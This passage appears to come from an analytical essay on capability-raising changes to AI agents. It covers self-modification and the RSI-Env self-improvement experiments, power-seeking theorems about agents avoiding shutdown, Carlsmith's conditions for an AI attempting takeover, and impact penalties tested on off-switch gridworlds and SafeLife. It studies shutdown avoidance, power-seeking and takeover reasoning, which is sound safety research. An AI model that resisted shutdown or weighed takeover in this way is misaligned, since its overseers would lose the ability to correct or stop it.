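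Real agents don't choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider a realistic agent whose plan is worse than the best one by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. If a self-change will cost the agent $\delta$ from time $t$ onwards, discounting reduces that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent evaluates it at the start. The agent may therefore accept the change whenever $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon$, so the expected loss at time $t$ can be as large as

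$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where the second term is the most there is to lose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent can lose at most 0.03 out of a possible 100 after 100 steps, and 1.5 after 500. After about 920 steps it can lose everything. An agent that cares less about the future can deteriorate faster. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it can lose everything after fewer than 70 steps.

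Mistakes in what the agent knows or values don't compound in this way. If its utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$ at each step, but it chooses perfectly by that function, it loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 2$ out of 100. Such an agent has no reason to adopt changes that look bad to it, so its later versions make the same mistakes as the first.

Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and don't claim that agents will usually do this badly. But their result limits what we can infer from Everitt and colleagues' proof. A nearly rational agent could accept a skill that ruins its other skills, or even accept a new goal, if most of the harm comes late enough.

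### RSI-Env

Current AI systems can change themselves in measurable ways. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide these changes into updates to the model's weights and updates to the software around it, such as its prompts, memory and tools. They describe software updates as usually faster and easier to reverse. Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, let a system change both its weights and the surrounding software, which they call the *harness*.

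The experiments started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and a very simple harness. In each run, the system had up to ten three-hour rounds to improve itself, and each accepted version carried out the next round. A separate controller checked whether a new version worked, but not whether it was better. In the general run, the system was told to improve its capabilities while avoiding losses elsewhere, and it had to choose the direction. In other runs, the instructions named a broad area, such as knowledge or "agentic" work with computer tools. The system was not given the names of the tests or its scores on them in any of these runs.

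Qu and colleagues then tested the results on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (practical computer tasks), and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

| Benchmark | Items | At the start | General run | Knowledge run | Agentic run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 65.2% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
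| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 12.4% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The general run changed only the harness. The knowledge run first changed the harness, which raised the SimpleQA score to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%.

Each column after the start comes from a single run. Qu and colleagues tried every question three times, which reduces the noise in testing one finished system but doesn't show what a second run with the same instructions would have produced. The general run's gain on AIME is only one problem out of 30. If we treat the questions as random samples and the two scores as independent, the standard error of a change is about 13 points for AIME, 5 for GPQA and 2.5 for SimpleQA. Using the same questions both times should make the comparison somewhat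 more precise. The knowledge run's gain on SimpleQA and loss on GPQA are therefore the most convincing changes, and its 13-point gain on AIME could easily be luck.

The AIME scores in the main comparison are also odd because every one is a whole number of problems out of 30, while an average over three attempts would usually fall between whole numbers. The scores may be based on fewer answers than the description suggests.

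Taken at face value, the general run has an effect profile of (8.0, 3.3, −3.4, −4.8) in percentage points. The average is 0.8 and the deviation is 5.2, so the run fails both the spread test and the dominance test. Despite its instructions, it resembles the refit more than the processor. The knowledge run's profile is (−12.2, 13.4, −6.8, 6.0), with an average of 0.1 and a deviation of 10.1. It isn't capability-raising either, but "goal-specific" fits poorly because its largest measured gain is in mathematics, not knowledge. In both runs, the system improved at some abilities and got worse at others.

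The agentic run comes closest to a general improvement. Three scores rose and one fell slightly. The average change was 5.5 points with a deviation of 6.9, so the run just misses the cut-off of the spread test. It just passes if we use the logarithm of the ratio between success rates instead (average 0.18, deviation 0.16). On that scale the averages for the general and knowledge runs become negative, because Terminal-Bench scores started so low that losing a few tasks is a large proportional loss.

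Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same starting system from outside. With the general instructions, Sol's version scored lower than the starting system on all four benchmarks, while Astra's scored higher on GPQA and AIME and lower on the other two. None of the twelve runs without benchmark feedback raised all four scores. Asking for a general improvement therefore doesn't guarantee one, but with one run per condition we can't say how often one would occur.

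### Benchmarks as goals

A benchmark is a collection of goals, one for each question or task, and the score is the share that the system achieves. As in the workshop, the result depends on how the goals are weighted. With equal weights on the four benchmarks, the general run gains 0.8 points on average, but with equal weights on the 817 questions and tasks, it loses 1.2 points, because SimpleQA contains more than half of them. The same change raises the knowledge run's average gain from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

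Benchmark scores fit algorithm-relative power well in one respect, because the prompt gives the system a goal and the score measures what the system achieves with its own limited abilities. But benchmarks only cover goals that someone can state in a prompt, with answers that can be marked right or wrong. They don't measure how well the system would pursue a goal of its own over several months. If the system changed itself in a way that rewrote such a goal, every score might stay the same, provided it still answered the questions.

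The list of goals must also stay the same when the agent changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) assumes this explicitly, scoring every version of an agent on one distribution of user tasks that doesn't depend on the agent. RSI-Env similarly keeps its four benchmarks outside the part of the environment that the system can edit, so the system can't raise its score by changing the test.

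That theory also includes a second kind of task, in which the agent uses records of its failures to write its next modification. None of the four benchmarks tests this directly. A change that made the system much better at improving itself, but no better at answering questions, would have an effect profile of zeros until a later version used the new ability.

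## Using the classification to predict or restrain AI agents

If an option would help an agent whatever its goal, we might expect the agent to take it even if we don't know the goal. The workshop robot, for example, would accept a free processor whichever job it was trying to do. Designers who aren't sure they gave an agent the right goal could also penalise it for becoming more capable in general. Researchers have tried both ideas, which depend on facts that the classification leaves out.

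### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Suppose the robot is in a corridor and can either enter one of three rooms for good or switch itself off for good. It maximises its long-run average reward, and the off state has a reward like any other state. If a reward function ranks the off state first, swapping that state's reward with a room's makes entering that room the best choice. Because there are three rooms, for every reward function that favours switching off, three others favour staying on.

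Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we can relabel the states so that every long-run pattern of visits available after switching off is also available after staying on, then in every orbit, staying on is optimal for at least as many reward functions as switching off.

This prediction applies to each room as well as to shutdown. For three quarters of the goals, for example, the best destination is somewhere other than the first room. The result covers any single state in which an agent could stay forever. Shutdown stands out only because we compare it with all the alternatives together, and we still can't predict where the robot will go instead.

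The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally, always knows which state it is in, and faces finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli later showed that retargetability can replace the optimality assumption. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

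### Goals that survive training

Training shapes an AI system's goal, so the goal is not a random draw from an orbit. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call these the *training-compatible* goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

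Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so we can swap those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it can reach $n$ suitable states by carrying on, they show by swapping rewards that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states.

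A state is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it often enough. In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, at the next step, but it collects another state's reward on every visit. The discounted number of visits has to be greater than one. For a state that the agent reaches after $k$ steps and never leaves, this means

$$\frac{\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma} > 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, any such state within 22 steps is suitable, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it has to be one step away.

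Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, the discount rate is high, and no state from training is reachable from the new situation. The assumption about negative rewards matters because an agent that expected only negative rewards would benefit from shutting down.

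The assumption that training picks a goal at random is the hardest to accept, and the CoinRun result is evidence against it. In new levels, the agent went to the end of the level, as it had in training. If training had picked at random among all the compatible reward functions, the agent's behaviour in new levels would have had nothing to do with what it had learned. Agents seem to carry over features of the situations they know, so the rewards of unfamiliar states aren't interchangeable. An agent that had learned to stop when told might carry that over as well, or it might have learned only to keep going. Classifying an option as capability-raising measures the share of a goal family that it helps, but to predict what a trained agent will do, we also need to know how training weights the goals in that family.

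### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe need three claims: that some things would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and few would like to.

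Thorstad doesn't think Turner and colleagues' theorems establish this claim. Avoiding shutdown mainly makes it hard to stop an agent that is already pursuing something catastrophic. An agent might also avoid shutdown so that it can save the whales. A capability-raising option puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, and whether that is bad for people depends on the goals.

In another objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. If we accept this, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, but then we could no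 longer use the number of states to predict that it will avoid shutdown.

The second answer seems right to me, and it raises the problem of splitting goals again. Entering Dreamland helps with most goals only if the family has a separate goal for every way of counting sheep. Turner points out that an agent's own encoding determines its states, so we could check this for a particular agent, but we can't use the theorem to decide it for agents in general.

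Thorstad also doubts that permuting an agent's values shows how it could easily have turned out. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange these values, and 18 of them rank a crime highest, but it doesn't follow that this person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Thorstad thinks that capable AI systems will similarly learn enough about morality to make the worst permutations unlikely, and reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research when asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. This is good evidence that the model knew what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task.

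Gallow doubts the step before this one. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow argues that desires chosen at random make some choices more likely but guarantee none, and that the size of the effect depends on how we specify their distribution. Gallow still finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later. But Thorstad explains that disempowering people may close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent biased towards keeping options open also need not try to make them as secure as possible. Tarsney points out that Gallow and Thorstad find that the prediction lacks support but don't claim to show that it is false.

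Researchers can also test for pursuit directly. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests the language model OLMo-3, at different stages of training, on six kinds of task based on the classic convergent drives. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting towards an "instrumental rate". This rate measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. But it is at least a measure of pursuit, whereas an effect profile records only how useful something would be.

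### Power within easy reach

Agents with different goals may want different kinds of power, as in the eliminator and booster examples. Tarsney argues that this matters less if an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent can do better than that. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent can choose any of four outcomes and get it with probability 0.97, while each of the other three has probability 0.01. A hard-to-please agent expects a utility of 0.97, far more than with either tool. An easy-to-please agent expects 0.99, only slightly less than with the eliminator.

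Tarsney expects much weaker predictions in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Pursuing power there is risky and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life. One agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. If very deferential friends are ordering a pizza, and each could get any topping just by suggesting it, they all have absolute power over the order.

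*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, breaks the decision down further. To attempt a takeover rationally, an AI system has to be able to plan, act on its plans, carry them through, and consider takeover as one of them. It has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to take over and then use the power. The attempt must also be worthwhile, which depends on five factors. In a simple form, the system attempts a takeover if

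$$p\,(A - I) + (1-p)\,F > B.$$

Here $p$ is the system's estimate of its chance of success, $A$ is the value it places on the world after a successful takeover, $I$ is its aversion to what it would have to do on the way, $F$ is the value of a failed attempt, and $B$ is the value of the best plan that doesn't involve takeover.

Suppose $A = 1$, $F = 0$ and $I = 0$. A system that could get 0.9 without a takeover will attempt one only if its chance of success is above 90%, while a system that could get only 0.5 needs a chance above 50%. If the first system also has an aversion of 0.1 to the lying or violence involved, it won't try even if it is certain to succeed.

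If takeover is capability-raising, $A$ will be higher than $B$ for most goals, at least if the system would keep what it had before. But the classification doesn't show how much higher, and it has no bearing on $I$ or $F$. Other capability-raising interventions, such as faster planning, can also increase $p$.

Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on takeover being easy. If the system is almost sure to succeed, $p$ is close to 1. If there are many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its inhibitions, so $I$ is close to 0. Any small advantage of $A$ over $B$ is then enough. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that has the task of making at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. He finds the example silly in an instructive way, because it makes sense only if the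 AI gives up almost nothing by taking over.

If taking over the world requires sacrifices, an agent's other motives affect whether it would try. Someone who wanted one paperclip and a week with their family would stay at home if takeover required a month away. An agent that would like to rule a flourishing kingdom may also not want one that it had to destroy to conquer. Carlsmith adds that if developers can select strongly among possible motivations, it matters less what most of those motivations would favour, and regards whether developers can do so as an open empirical question.

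### Penalising changes in ability

If we can't be sure that an agent will leave power alone, we can try to make gaining it unattractive. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a task reward $R$ and also a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The *Q-value* $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is, as AXRP puts it in plain words, how well the agent can achieve goal $R_i$ if it takes the action $a$ in the state $s$. The method compares this with the Q-value of doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

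$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator is the scaling term. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each with a Q-value of 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes them to 12 and 9. The changes add up to 3 and the scaling term is 20, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is about 0.10. Multiplying both auxiliary reward functions by a hundred would not change the penalty.

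The constant $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing it according to how badly the designers think they may have specified the task. It is easy to set too high. In their experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could then achieve none of the auxiliary goals. This made the penalty's numerator and scaling term equal, so an agent with a reward of 1 for the goal received $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

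The numerator adds up the sizes of the entries in an effect profile, ignoring their signs, so it treats a small change for every goal like a large change for one. The penalty is still better at catching general effects, because the designers choose only a few auxiliary goals. If an effect matters to 1% of the goals they might choose, there is a 95% chance that it matters to none of five goals chosen at random. An effect on every goal can be detected with a single auxiliary goal.

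Penalising gains can discourage an agent from evading shutdown, even though we don't mind if it becomes better able to do what we want. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off unless it acts. If it hides, it will be able to achieve every auxiliary goal better than if it does nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from that step on. If it instead compared its situation with a world in which it had never acted, a robot that had rescued a vase from a conveyor belt would keep being penalized because the vase survived. It could avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

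### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids. In four of them the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned 1 for saving a vase from a conveyor belt. Each grid had one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner for good, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers deducted 2 from the agent's score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. By default, the method used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each with random rewards between 0 and 1.

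| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, planning with a perfect model | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same penalty, learned without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

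Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. The version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. After doing nothing for one step, the agent could still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it now seemed to make little difference. In Turner and colleagues' illustration, with one auxiliary goal of staying on and $\gamma = 0.996$, the change in Q-value is 1 when the agent looks one step ahead and 250 when it compares staying on with being shut down. The full method simulated several steps, which let it detect the larger change.

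In the crate grid, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's prospects of achieving different goals rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to find one that involved the crate. But researchers designed each of these tiny worlds to show one side effect, and only the off-switch grid involved anything like holding on to power.

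### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die. The paper said that attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, attempted that research.

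The agents earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The task reward ignored green cells, while the side-effect score measured how far they ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Because random rewards for every possible picture of the grid would have been too hard to learn, the researchers trained a small network to compress each picture into one number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, run without any penalty.

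| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty on any change to the grid prevented more side effects than this one in the second and third tasks, but agents trained with it earned less reward. The researchers generally ran each method five times on each of four sets of eight levels and tested the agents on their training levels. Results varied noticeably between sets.

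Surprisingly, one auxiliary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes so many goals harder to achieve that almost any goal will reflect the damage, which fits the idea that the method mainly detects general effects. Two findings complicate this explanation. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, whereas more goals had helped in the small grids. The reward also rose in two tasks, so the penalty may have both restrained the agents and helped them learn.

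The agents were again sensitive to $\lambda$, which rose gradually during training to a final value of 0.1. With a final value of 0.5 they became more cautious, and with higher values they stopped moving. The experiments showed that the method could reduce damage, but none of the four tasks tested whether the penalty would stop an agent from gaining power, because a SafeLife agent has no resources to hoard and nobody to outwit.

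### Penalising gains in the agent's own goal

Turner later proposed dropping the separate auxiliary goals and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. When the penalty depends on auxiliary goals, a clever agent might become far better at its own goal while its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary ones stays the same, for example by building a machine that holds it back whenever it works on them. In Turner's version, the agent still receives its task reward but is penalised for putting itself in a position to earn much more later. Turner tried this version on the off-switch grid.

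Since the new penalty uses only one goal, it can't distinguish general capability from goal-specific help. A robot whose goal is to make brackets would receive a larger penalty for the jig than for the processor, even though the processor is the one that would worry us if the robot's goal turned out to be wrong. The robot would also receive no penalty for breaking a vase that was irrelevant to making brackets, whereas random auxiliary goals might have protected the vase. An agent can avoid either penalty by building up power outside itself, for instance in other systems that act on its behalf.

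### Tasks that need general capability

Some tasks are impossible without the kind of gain that these penalties discourage. Suppose a customer needs the boat within 30 hours. The robot can meet that deadline only with the processor, so a penalty that stops it from fitting the processor also stops it from delivering the boat on time. The same would be true of a research assistant that had to learn a new branch of mathematics to answer a question, because the mathematics would help with many other questions.

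Designers could choose a penalty that allows modest gains in capability and blocks large ones. If the processor doubles the attainable value of every auxiliary goal, the penalty for fitting it is $\lambda$. A change that multiplied those values by ten would incur a penalty of $9\lambda$. If the boat earns a reward of 1 and we ignore discounting, any $\lambda$ between 1/9 and 1 would allow the processor and block the tenfold gain. But the designers would have to know how much capability the task required, and a harder task might require the tenfold gain.

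In the gridworld paper, Turner and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does its task effectively. That works if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. In the boat example, the robot first succeeds at the same setting that first makes it twice as fast at every other job. Developers may also have reasons to keep lowering $\lambda$. The SafeLife paper warns that where the penalty reduces performance, developers may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage.
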